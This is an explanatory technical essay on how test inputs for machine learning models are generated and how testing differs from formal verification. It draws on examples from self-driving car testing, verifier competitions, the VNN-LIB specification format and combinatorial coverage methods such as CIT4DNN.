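# Generating test inputs for machine learning models, and how testing differs from mathematical verification

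## What testing and verification can each show about a model

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. An image classifier, for example, uses millions of numbers to compute a label from the pixels of a photograph. Training adjusts these numbers until the classifier labels most of the example photographs correctly. Nobody can tell from reading the numbers how the classifier will behave on a new photograph, so engineers use testing and verification to find out. Testing means running the model on chosen inputs and observing the outputs, while verification means proving mathematically that a statement about the model holds for every input in some set.

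Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, review both as routes to certification, the process in which a manufacturer shows an authority that a product behaves correctly. They draw the line between the two at the guarantee. A verification technique has to provide one: a plain yes or a counterexample, an approximation whose error lies on a known side, or a statistical bound where a proof is out of reach. A testing technique provides none, and in exchange it needs much less computation and copes with larger networks. (Statistical bounds come from running the model on samples, so they belong with testing here.)

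The input space is the set of all inputs a model could receive, or the part of that set that a claim covers. A property is a statement about inputs and outputs that should always hold, such as "rotating this photograph by up to five degrees leaves its label unchanged". A failure is an input on which the model violates the property or gives a wrong output, and a counterexample is a specific input shown to violate a stated property. Recognising a wrong label requires a source of correct labels, which software engineers call an oracle.

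Much of the literature concerns one property, local robustness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a model as locally robust at an input x\*, for a given distance ε, if every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε receives the same class as x\*.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of these models are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. For each pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network computes a linear formula, and each added neuron can double the number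 of patterns.

The two-neuron network is about the smallest example that still has this difficulty. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, so its input space is a square, and it computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

For x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25 the two sums are 0.75 and 0.25, both neurons are active, and y = 1. Two more inputs show the other cases:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | gradient of y |
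|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 | (2, 0) |
| 0.2 | −0.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | (1, −1) |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The gradient in the last column lists the rate at which y changes as each input increases. At the first point, raising x1 by 0.01 raises y by 0.02, while a small change in x2 has no effect because one neuron's output rises by as much as the other's falls. At the third point, both neurons output zero and the gradient is zero, so it doesn't show how to change the inputs to increase y.

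The largest value that y reaches anywhere on the square is 2. Three properties follow, two true and one false:

- y is at most 3 (true)
- y is at most 2.5 (true)
- y is at most 1.999 (false, on a small part of the square)

All three inputs in the table satisfy all three properties. An engineer who knew only the table would have the same evidence for the false property as for the true ones.

### Held-out accuracy and rare inputs

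Developers usually keep part of their data out of training, run the finished model on it, and report the share of correct outputs. This held-out accuracy estimates an average over the distribution that supplied the data. Each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so rare kinds barely affect the result. Pei, Wang and colleagues argue in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that a randomly selected test set often covers few or none of the unusual inputs on which safety depends, and that gathering more data blindly wastes labour and still misses many of them.

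A model can score well on a random test set and still fail in rare, difficult situations. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for difficult situations, such as debris on the road, awkward construction zones and vehicles cutting in. Their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers rejected about 70 per cent of those, leaving about 0.03 per cent of the driving. A random test set of 10,000 miles would contain roughly three such miles, and a model that failed on all three could still score 99.97 per cent. The 0.03 per cent depends on Waymo's own criteria and excludes any difficult situations the filter missed, but even if the share were several times larger, failing on all of them would barely lower the average score.

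Language models, which generate text, are tested on far fewer queries than they receive in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a behaviour occurs once in a million queries, an evaluation of 1,000 queries has about a one in a thousand chance of showing it, while a billion queries will produce it about a thousand times. This can happen even when the evaluation and deployment queries are of the same kind.

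People who work on driving call such inputs corner cases. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, found that some authors use the term for any input that makes a model behave wrongly, while others use it for rare combinations of input values. They adopt the first meaning themselves. *Corner case data description and detection* (2021) formalizes this meaning by defining x as a corner case if a small perturbation of x can lead the model to an output that differs from the true label of x. This definition includes some inputs that the model classifies correctly, if they are close enough to a boundary between classes.

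Other definitions of a corner case rely mainly on rarity. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) includes data that occur infrequently or represent a critical situation. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) measures novelty against the data already observed. It distinguishes a new kind of object in an otherwise familiar scene from a shift that affects the whole sensor image while the objects stay familiar.

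The two meanings of "corner case" cover different inputs. A horse on a motorway is rare whether or not the car brakes for it, and a classifier may misread an ordinary stop sign after a slight change in brightness. It is clearer to use "corner case" only for rare or extreme inputs and rare combinations of ordinary conditions, and to call a wrong output a failure. Researchers can then measure how often corner cases and failures coincide. Houben and colleagues say only that rare inputs might challenge a model.

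### A lower bound and an upper bound on failures

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot argue against relying on tests. If testing finds n inputs on which a system fails, the engineer can conclude that at least n such inputs exist, which is a lower bound on the number of failures. A security guarantee requires an upper bound, some reason to believe that at most n exist. They cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who made the same complaint about ordinary programs: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

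The three inputs in the table produced no counterexample to "y is at most 1.999", so the lower bound on failures remains zero. A single input with y above 1.999 would disprove the claim. No number of passing tests can prove that "y is at most 2.5", because the square has infinitely many points, but a mathematical proof would lower the upper bound on failures to zero.

Goodfellow and Papernot worried about attackers, who have no reason to choose inputs from the tester's list. A model may withstand the fast gradient sign method, which needs little computation because it takes only one step in the direction the gradient indicates, and still be fooled by an attack that searches more extensively. Testers can seldom try every input. Pei and colleagues calculate that a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit has up to 2^784 variants, or about 10^236, if each pixel may change by the smallest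 possible amount. When the inputs are few enough to try them all, though, exhaustive testing amounts to a proof. Pixels take whole-number values, so all the rotations of an image within a given range produce only finitely many distinct pictures. VeriVis, a tool by Pei and colleagues, runs the model on each of them.

Engineers often want to know what share of the input space fails, not just whether any input does. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, call this share the violation rate and compute it by repeated splitting. Their procedure uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any failure, and then whether it contains any input that satisfies the property. If it contains both, the procedure halves the region and repeats the checks on each half, until every piece is entirely good or entirely bad. On a toy network with two inputs and a grid of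 10,201 points, they counted 8,951 failures, a rate of 87.7 per cent. They also proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient exact method, and the exact procedure soon becomes unusable as networks grow.

A verifier that stops splitting early can still bound the violation rate. If it has proved 95 per cent of a region safe and 1 per cent entirely unsafe, with no verdict on the remaining 4 per cent, the violation rate lies between 1 and 5 per cent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, do this with probabilities in place of areas. They assume that the input follows a Gaussian distribution, always split the undecided piece with the most probability, and stop when the total undecided probability falls below a threshold. Their method gives the kind of upper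 bound that Goodfellow and Papernot asked for, on networks as small as an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. The bound is only as reliable as the Gaussian assumption. Random sampling can also give an upper bound on a failure rate, but with a stated confidence instead of certainty, and only for the distribution that supplied the samples.

Goodfellow and Papernot separate the choice of method from a second choice, which inputs to check. An engineer may care only about naturally occurring inputs or about arbitrary ones, including inputs that an attacker designs, and either method can go with either set:

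| | Naturally occurring inputs | Arbitrary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Accuracy on a held-out test set | Accuracy on a test set after an attack has altered it |
| Verification | Limits on the error rate from statistical learning theory | Proof that the class stays constant around a given input |

Statistical learning theory, in the lower left cell, sets limits on a model's error on new data that comes from the same source as its training data. Goodfellow and Papernot note that these limits are often too conservative for engineers to use. They conclude that testing on natural inputs is enough for traditional applications, and that security requires verification on unusual inputs. The claim about traditional applications is hard to reconcile with the Waymo figures. A loose horse on the motorway involves no attacker, yet an ordinary test set will almost never contain one.

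### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, or to find a counterexample. It returns "true", "false" or, if it can do neither, "unknown". Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if it returns "true" only for true properties. They call it complete if it returns "true" for every true property, given enough time and within the class of networks and properties it handles. They warn that other authors use different terms.

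On the two-neuron network, a sound verifier never returns "true" for "y is at most 1.999", which is false. A complete verifier returns "true" for the other two properties, "y is at most 2.5" and "y is at most 3", which are both true. A verifier that is sound but incomplete might prove the bound of 3 and return "unknown" for 2.5. As *FAME* (2026) explains, this usually happens because the verifier computes an outer estimate of the network's possible outputs. If the estimate satisfies a property, so does the network. But a loose estimate may violate a property that the network satisfies, so "unknown" is not evidence of a failure.

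The definitions also apply to testing. Suppose a program searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none. Szász and colleagues observe that this program is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples and the program will always return "true" for it. The program is not sound, because it may also fail to find a counterexample when the property is false, as it did with the three inputs in the table. A "true" result therefore doesn't guarantee that the property holds.

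### Verification since 2017

Goodfellow and Papernot had good reason to write that verification was "in its infancy" and that "so far we only know how to test". The first system they describe, from 2010, handled one hidden layer with fewer than a dozen neurons. A later one could handle full-size image classifiers, but it assumed that only some of the neurons mattered for each input, so it could miss attacks that used the others. The third, Reluplex, used the piecewise linear form of ReLU networks to verify larger ones.

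The field has advanced since those remarks were made. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

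That success rate does not carry over to networks in general, because the people who propose the benchmarks design them to be solvable with current tools. The vision transformers in the contest, for example, have two or three layers, and the property lets each pixel change by at most 1/255 of its range. The best tools still fail on some harder questions. On six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, the tool that later won the contest left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each, and on one of the six it left 14 per cent undecided. Ladner and colleagues write that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

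Two of the objections from 2017 concern what to prove, and faster tools do not remove them. A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one input, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs that need such a proof. The neighbourhoods are also small and somewhat arbitrary in shape, because researchers choose them so that everyone will agree that the class should not change inside them. Neither objection applies to some problems. An engineer can write down the input space of a controller with a few numerical inputs, and one benchmark in the 2026 contest requires proofs over the entire state space of control tasks with two to six dimensions.

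No such description exists for photographs. Pei and colleagues concede that their tools, like others in the field, check properties around individual inputs. They hope the results generalise to other data from the same source, an assumption that held-out accuracy also depends on.

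## Deciding what counts as a failure

A program can generate thousands of new inputs for a model, but none comes with a label, so testers need another oracle, meaning a way to decide whether an output is correct. In ordinary software testing, the tester writes down the expected output for each input. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) points out that nobody can do this when the model's job is to predict an answer no one specified in advance. Some conventional programs have the same problem, and Elaine Weyuker discussed such "non-testable" programs in 1982. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still describes the oracle problem as an open challenge that requires human involvement.

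Oracles make two kinds of mistake. They can report a failure when the output was acceptable, which is a false alarm, or accept a wrong output, which is a missed failure.

### Human labels

The most direct oracle is a person who looks at the input and writes down the right answer. According to Yoo in *Test Adequacy & Input Generation for DNNs*, human judgement is often the only effective oracle for photographs, video and speech, but it is extremely expensive.

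Testers try to label the inputs a model seems most likely to get wrong first. DeepGini scores each input by adding up the squares of the probabilities a classifier gives to the classes and subtracting the total from 1. Two classes with probabilities of 0.5 each give a score of 0.5, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. People then label the inputs with the highest scores. This saves labour when the model gives its wrong answers fairly low probabilities, but a wrong answer with a high probability gets a low score and is labelled late.

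People also disagree, especially about questions of degree. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) asked 63 people to rate short videos of a simulated car driven by a neural network. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Nine of the twelve questionnaires scored between 0.2 and 0.4, and the researchers discarded two that scored lower. The average ratings still fell as the car strayed further from the centre of its lane, with a correlation of −0.64, but one person's rating of one clip is much weaker evidence than an average.

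### Disagreement between models

Differential testing needs no labels. The tester runs two or more models built for the same task on the same input and treats any disagreement as a sign of an error.

Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 5 photographs in the same set of 100, and a test reports a failure wherever their labels differ. If they mislabel different photographs, the test reports 10 failures, and half of those are false alarms for an engineer responsible for only one classifier. If they give the same wrong labels to the same 5 photographs, the test reports nothing and misses every failure.

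Shared failures are a realistic worry. Marijan and Gotlieb, citing 1986 work by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, say that several implementations of one specification can contain the same errors. Neural networks often also share training data, which is another reason they may fail on the same inputs. Adding a third or fourth model helps only if at least one of them gets the input right. DeepXplore, a 2017 tool that looks for inputs on which several networks disagree, has the same limit.

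When the output is a number, two models may disagree without either being wrong. For example, two steering models may choose angles of 2 degrees and 4 degrees on the same bend and both keep the car in its lane, so the tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a failure.

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation links the outputs of one model on two inputs. In Yoo's example, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x), so a tester can check a sine program without knowing any correct values. Similarly, reversing the sign of x2 in the two-neuron network swaps the values of h1 and h2, so y should stay the same. It is 1.1 at both (0.2, −0.9) and (0.2, 0.9).

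If the relation holds for the task, a violation proves that something is wrong. A pass is much weaker evidence that the network is correct, because a network that always output zero would also satisfy the mirror relation.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to self-driving cars in *DeepTest*. They tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a public challenge run by the company Udacity. Each network predicts a steering angle from camera images. The researchers' tool, also called DeepTest, alters recorded frames in nine ways: changing the brightness, changing the contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating, blurring, adding fog and adding rain. It can also combine alterations, and it keeps the combinations that activate neurons no earlier image had activated.

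Rain does not move the road, so the simplest relation would require the same steering angle with and without it. Tian and colleagues rejected this version because a car can safely steer at slightly different angles, and a strict test would raise many false alarms. Their oracle compares the network's angle on the altered image with the human label for the original frame. It reports a failure when

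(human label − angle on altered image)² > λ × MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a number the tester chooses. The angles run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees.

Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06. Suppose that the human label for a frame is 0, straight ahead, and that Chauffeur steers 10 degrees to one side after the filter adds rain. The squared error is (10/25)² = 0.16. The oracle reports a failure if λ = 2, which sets the limit at 0.12, but not if λ = 3, which raises it to 0.18.

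The table shows what this choice did to the real counts, which cover all three networks. The tolerance in degrees follows from Chauffeur's error:

| λ | Tolerance for Chauffeur | Reported failures, rain | Reported failures, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 2 | 8.7° | 2,650 | 6,503 |
| 3 | 10.6° | 1,483 | 5,452 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 63 | 2,801 |

Every row uses the same networks and images, but the number of reported failures falls by 99 per cent in rain and 69 per cent in fog between the first row and the last. A statement such as "the tool found 741 failures in rain" therefore means little without the tolerance.

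The formula has two odd effects. First, the tolerance grows with the network's own error, so the least accurate network gets the most lenient test. At λ = 5, Epoch may be wrong by 17.7 degrees and Rambo by only 12.5. Second, at λ = 1, any frame on which the network already had an above-average error counts as a failure even if the rain doesn't change the network's prediction.

Some alterations, such as rotating a picture by 30 degrees, can change the correct answer. For the simple alterations (everything except rain, fog and combinations), Tian and colleagues therefore counted only those whose mean squared error stayed within a margin ε of the original error. This removes many false alarms but can hide failures, because a mild blur that misled the network on most frames would raise the average error and be excluded. The margin matters as much as λ. With λ = 5, the simple alterations produced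 95 reports at ε = 0.01 and 641 at ε = 0.05.

The researchers highlight a total of 6,339 reports, obtained with λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. Fog contributed 4,448, combined alterations 820, rain 741 and simple alterations 330. Most of the total, 4,112 reports or 65 per cent, came from one network, Rambo, under the fog filter. The researchers inspected the reports by hand and judged 130, about 2 per cent, to be false alarms, though they call this check subjective and approximate. It covered only reported images, so it gives no estimate of missed failures. There may be many, since other researchers use much tighter tolerances. *Incorporating Orientations into End-to-end Driving Model for Steering Control* (2021), for example, allows 5 degrees and mentions another group that allows 6.

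### Outcomes in a simulator

A fixed tolerance for steering error doesn't account for the road, since an error of five degrees may be harmless on a wide, slow street but dangerous on a narrow bend. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) cites studies in which mean squared error poorly predicted performance in the field, because testers cannot trace how small errors on single images add up to a failure.

In a simulator, the model drives the car, so each steering error affects the next image the model receives. The oracle is a program that checks the record of the whole drive, for instance to see whether the car hit something or left its lane. Most earlier work used only one such check, according to *scenoRITA* (2021), which uses five, including checks for collisions, speeding, fast acceleration and hard braking. The speeding check allows the car to exceed the limit by a set amount, because keeping to the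 limit can be dangerous when other cars are going much faster.

Collision checks rarely raise false alarms about what happened in the simulation, but they miss bad driving that doesn't cause a collision. Jahangirova and colleagues built a finer oracle from measurements such as distance from the lane centre and variation in steering. They recorded these measurements for a network that drives well and set each threshold at the highest value recorded, so the good network necessarily raised no alarms. If its highest values on two measurements were 0.5 and 0.6, a drive that scored 1.5 and 0.3 would fail on the first.

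To test this oracle, they made 100 damaged copies of two driving networks and removed 39 that crashed or crossed a line. A check for crashes and line crossings would have passed the remaining 61. The new oracles caught between 73 and 100 per cent of the damaged networks, with false alarm rates between 0 and 7 per cent. The method depends on the choice of reference network, because it treats that network's behaviour as acceptable driving, whether good or bad.

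The simulator can also cause an apparent failure. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping network in three simulators, on the same 70-metre road with three curves. The car left its lane in two of the simulators but not in the third. Repeating a test in a single simulator can also give a different result, partly because of timing between the simulator and the driving software.

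Their remedy resembles differential testing, with simulators in place of models. They run each road in two simulators during the search and favour roads on which both show a failure. On average, 70 per cent of the failures found this way held up across simulators, against 47 per cent for a search in one simulator. Agreement between simulators has the same weakness as agreement between models. Two simulators may share an unrealistic feature, and a real failure may appear only in the more faithful one.

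### Properties as conditions on inputs and outputs

A verifier needs an exact property, which consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The standard file format for this is VNN-LIB, which the annual verification contest uses. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so its output condition is the opposite of the property. To check that y is at most 2.5 for the two-neuron network, an engineer writes:

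- Inputs: −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- Output: y > 2.5

No input meets these conditions, so the correct answer is "unsatisfiable", which means the property holds. With 1.999 in place of 2.5, the input (1, 0) meets them, because y is 2 there.

Local robustness takes the same form. Suppose that a classifier gives scores s1, s2 and s3 to three classes and puts the image x\* in class 1. If each pixel may change by at most ε, a counterexample satisfies:

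- Inputs: x\*ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x\*ᵢ + ε for every pixel i
- Output: s2 ≥ s1 or s3 ≥ s1

The contest also includes networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A rule for such a network might forbid the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Suppose that the network scores five pieces of advice and gives the one with the lowest score. With limits chosen for illustration, a counterexample satisfies:

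- Inputs: the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3 degrees of straight ahead, and flying within 3 degrees of directly towards this one
- Output: the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four

Engineers can write such a rule because the inputs include distance and direction, which a network that receives photographs is not given. Tian and colleagues considered it infeasible to fully specify how a car should drive, because that would mean recreating the logic of a human driver.

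An exact formula may not capture the behaviour we want. A classifier that gives every image the same label satisfies every local robustness property, no matter how many of those labels are wrong. If the perturbation bound ε is too large, a correct change of label counts as a violation.

Rounding makes tolerances necessary even here. Suppose the property is "y is less than 2.00005". It is true, since y never exceeds 2, but a checker that allows errors of 0.0001 would accept (1, 0) as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests had this flaw, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers applied the input conditions exactly. A tool whose counterexample met the output condition only within 0.0001 still received full points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had proved the property on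 the basis of that counterexample.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Version 1.0 of the format assumes one network with one input array and one output array, so it cannot directly express the mirror relation, which compares two runs of the same network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers worked around this by merging several networks into one file before verification. As a result, the verifier could no longer reuse results across identical copies, and it checked a different file from the one the engineers deployed.

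Version 2.0 allows several networks in a query, and a query can declare one to be a copy of another. Without its version line, the mirror relation looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 A[0]) (<= A[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 A[1]) (<= A[1] 1.0)))
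(assert (== C[0] A[0]))
(assert (== C[1] (- A[1])))
(assert (!= B[0] D[0]))
```

A and C are the two inputs, and C is A with the sign of its second number reversed. The last line requires the outputs to differ. If a verifier proves that no such pair exists, the metamorphic relation holds for the whole square, not just the pairs a tester tried. Engineers can use the same approach to state that an output never falls when a given input rises, or to compare a network with a retrained version of itself.

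Roy and colleagues describe three further additions. A query can cover a network with several inputs or outputs, such as a photograph together with data about it. It can also set conditions on values inside the network. Finally, it must state the type of number involved, because computers run networks with rounded numbers, while many verifiers treat the arithmetic as exact. The word "real" in the example allows the verifier to do this, and whoever writes the query accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it runs.

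Version 2.0 also has a formal grammar and an exact mathematical meaning for every query. Version 1.0 had neither, and different tools came to accept incompatible variants of it. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 contest came with a 2.0 version. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of these and fell back on version 1.0 when a benchmark used a construct they did not recognise.

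## Sampling corner cases from a described input space

A tester can generate test inputs by describing what the model may receive and sampling from that description. An engineer can write the description as a list of factors, such as light, weather and distance, or a second model can learn it from data. The tester needs no access to the model under test until the tests are ready to run.

### Extremes and combinations

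The two-neuron network has two factors, x1 and x2. Suppose a tester tries each factor at its two extremes and its middle, −1, 0 and 1, and runs all nine combinations. Three of them, (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), give y = 2 and disprove "y is at most 1.999". A random point would disprove it only about once in 4,000 tries. The extremes work well here because y is largest along the edge where x1 = 1. If the failures lay in a thin strip around x1 = 0.6, all nine tests would miss them.

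A tester of a driving system might list ten factors: time of day, weather, road surface, road type, glare, dirt on the camera, and the type, colour, distance and speed of the nearest object. If each factor has three possible values, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. At one minute per simulated drive, running them all would take 41 days.

Combinatorial interaction testing reduces the number by covering every combination of a few factors instead of all ten. In pairwise testing, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) defines it, the test set contains every possible pairing of values for every two factors. A table of such tests is a covering array, with one column per factor and one row per test. Four tests are enough for three factors with two values each:

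| Light | Weather | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Pedestrian |
| Day | Rain | Cyclist |
| Night | Dry | Cyclist |
| Night | Rain | Pedestrian |

Any two columns contain all four pairings of their values.

Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine pairings of values, so there are 405 pairings to cover. At least nine tests are needed, because each test covers only one pairing for any two factors. The true minimum is 14, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019), so testing takes 14 minutes instead of 41 days.

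According to NIST, the American standards institute, the exact minimum number of tests is generally unknown except for pairwise arrays of two-valued factors. Testers therefore often use greedy programs, which add one test at a time and try to cover as many new combinations as possible with each. These programs can also apply constraints to exclude combinations such as fresh snow at 30 °C.

### What a pairwise suite misses

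None of the four tests in the table includes a cyclist in the rain at night, so a model that fails only when all three conditions occur together would pass every test.

The 14-test suite has the same gap on a larger scale. Ten factors have 3,240 three-way combinations of values, and each test covers 120 of them, so 14 tests cover at most 1,680, or 52 per cent. For four-way combinations the limit is 17 per cent. A tester can use a three-way or four-way array instead, but a three-way array needs at least 27 tests and a four-way array at least 81, and both usually need more.

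*TestifAI* (2026) points out that pairwise testing assumes most failures involve only a few factors. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* cites evidence for this assumption from conventional software. Marijan and Gotlieb, however, object to a testing tool that handles only pairs, arguing that real systems typically have much higher levels of interaction.

A combination such as "night, rain, pedestrian" describes millions of possible photographs, and a neural network may handle one correctly and fail on the next. A covering array guarantees one test of each combination, but one test is weak evidence about how the network handles the other photographs that fit the same combination.

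### Where the list of factors comes from

Published taxonomies of corner cases can serve as checklists. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, distinguish five levels, ordered by how hard the cases are to detect:

- Pixel level: the image itself is faulty, for example overexposed.
- Domain level: the surroundings look different as a whole, as they might in another country.
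- Object level: an unfamiliar kind of object appears.
- Scene level: familiar objects appear in an unusual place or in unusual numbers.
- Scenario level: the difficulty lies in how a situation develops, for example when a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road.

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extended this scheme from cameras to radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It also added cases that arise from uncertainty in the method or its data, and a tester who has only a description of the road cannot list those cases.

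Brightness and blur can each be treated as a factor with a few values, but "unfamiliar object" can't, because the list of possible objects is endless, so researchers also collect examples. *CODA* (2022), a dataset by Li, Chen and colleagues, contains 1,500 real driving scenes with an average of four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. Recall is the share of the objects present that a detector finds, and standard object detectors trained on large driving datasets reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8 per cent on CODA. The researchers chose the scenes for their unusual objects, so the result shows how badly detectors handle such objects but not how often a car meets one.

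The operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, limits how long the list has to be. An example is "on motorways, in daylight, without snow". The definition in the automotive standard SAE J3016 includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and features of the road and traffic that must be present or absent. ISO 34503, published in 2023, sorts the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other vehicles. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks applicants to define the parameters of this domain for the learned component, and to check that their data are complete and representative.

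Counting combinations can measure how complete a dataset is, for example by the share of all pairings within the domain that appear in the data. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* also describes a set-difference version, which compares the combinations in two datasets. An engineer could use it to find combinations of conditions that occur in operation but not in the training data.

### Learning the factors from data

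Many kinds of image have no usable list of factors, but a variational autoencoder can learn one from the images alone. Its encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes each latent variable towards a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero.

In *Input Distribution Coverage* (2023), Dola, Dwyer and Soffa trained an autoencoder on dSprites, a set of artificial pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts. Each picture has 4,096 pixels, but five latent variables captured most of the variation. They appeared to correspond to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. A sixth hardly varied from picture to picture, so the researchers treated it as noise. Latent variables learned from real photographs may not have such clear meanings.

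Their method, also called input distribution coverage, treats the latent variables as factors and measures how many combinations a test set covers:

1. A separate detector removes images that do not resemble the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining image into latent values, and the method drops the noise variables.
3. The method discards images whose latent values lie outside a chosen range of distances from the centre of the latent space.
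4. It divides each variable into intervals of equal probability.
5. It counts the t-way combinations of intervals that the images cover and divides by the number that are possible within the chosen range.

In the researchers' worked example, a test set contains four images, and the detector removes one because it is entirely black. The autoencoder has ten latent variables, five of which are noise. Each of the other five is divided into four intervals, giving 20 intervals to cover. The three remaining images cover 11 of them, or 55 per cent, and two new images are enough to cover the other nine.

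The measure increases more with variety than with quantity. On dSprites, images limited to the two smallest sizes covered 60.6 per cent of the three-way combinations. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised this to 70.9 per cent, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2 per cent. The same pattern held in 585 of 750 comparisons.

Dola and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of failures a test set contains. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they built each test set by adding images to the previous one. Neither number could fall, so a correlation near 1 was almost inevitable. The same images also received different coverage scores under different autoencoders, so two scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same autoencoder, intervals and t.

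### Generating rare images with CIT4DNN

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) adapts the measure to generate test inputs. It chooses latent values and decodes them into new images, rather than encoding existing ones.

The tool defines rarity by distance from the centre of the latent space. With nine latent variables, most of the probability lies in a shell at a distance of about 3, and points much nearer or much further away are rare. The tester picks a band of probability, such as the points outside the most typical 99.99 per cent but inside the most typical 99.9999 per cent. The tool converts this band into two thin shells, one close to the centre and one far out.

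The inner shell is an odd source of corner cases. A normal distribution is densest at its centre, so samples from the inner shell are rare only because its volume is so small. The decoded images may be unusual mainly because every latent variable there is close to its average.

The tool then builds a covering array over the latent intervals, leaving out rows that cannot meet the shell. For each row, it picks a random point within the row's intervals. If the point misses the shell, a constraint solver finds one that lies in both the intervals and the shell. In the researchers' two-variable example, a row requires the first value to lie between −0.67 and 0 and the second between 0.67 and 3.25, while the outer shell covers distances of 2.898 to 3.255 from the centre. The random point is too close to the centre, so the solver replaces it with (−0.2, 3), which is about 3.01 away. The decoder turns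 this point into an image.

The array depends on the number of latent variables, not on what they mean, so testers can reuse it for any dataset with the same number. They can also swap its columns to get a new set of tests with almost no extra work.

For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the autoencoder has nine useful variables. With 20 intervals each, they form 512 billion nine-way combinations but at most 672,000 three-way ones. The tool used 14,658 images to cover all the possible three-way combinations in the most typical 99 per cent of the distribution.

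Dola and colleagues ran two models on every generated image and counted disagreements as failures. For models with a numerical output, the two answers had to have opposite signs and differ by more than 5 per cent of the output range. The shares below follow from their counts:

| Dataset | Disagreements, typical 99% | Disagreements, rare shells |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5.2% | 19.6% |
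| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN (digits in street scenes) | 18.6% | 24.6% |
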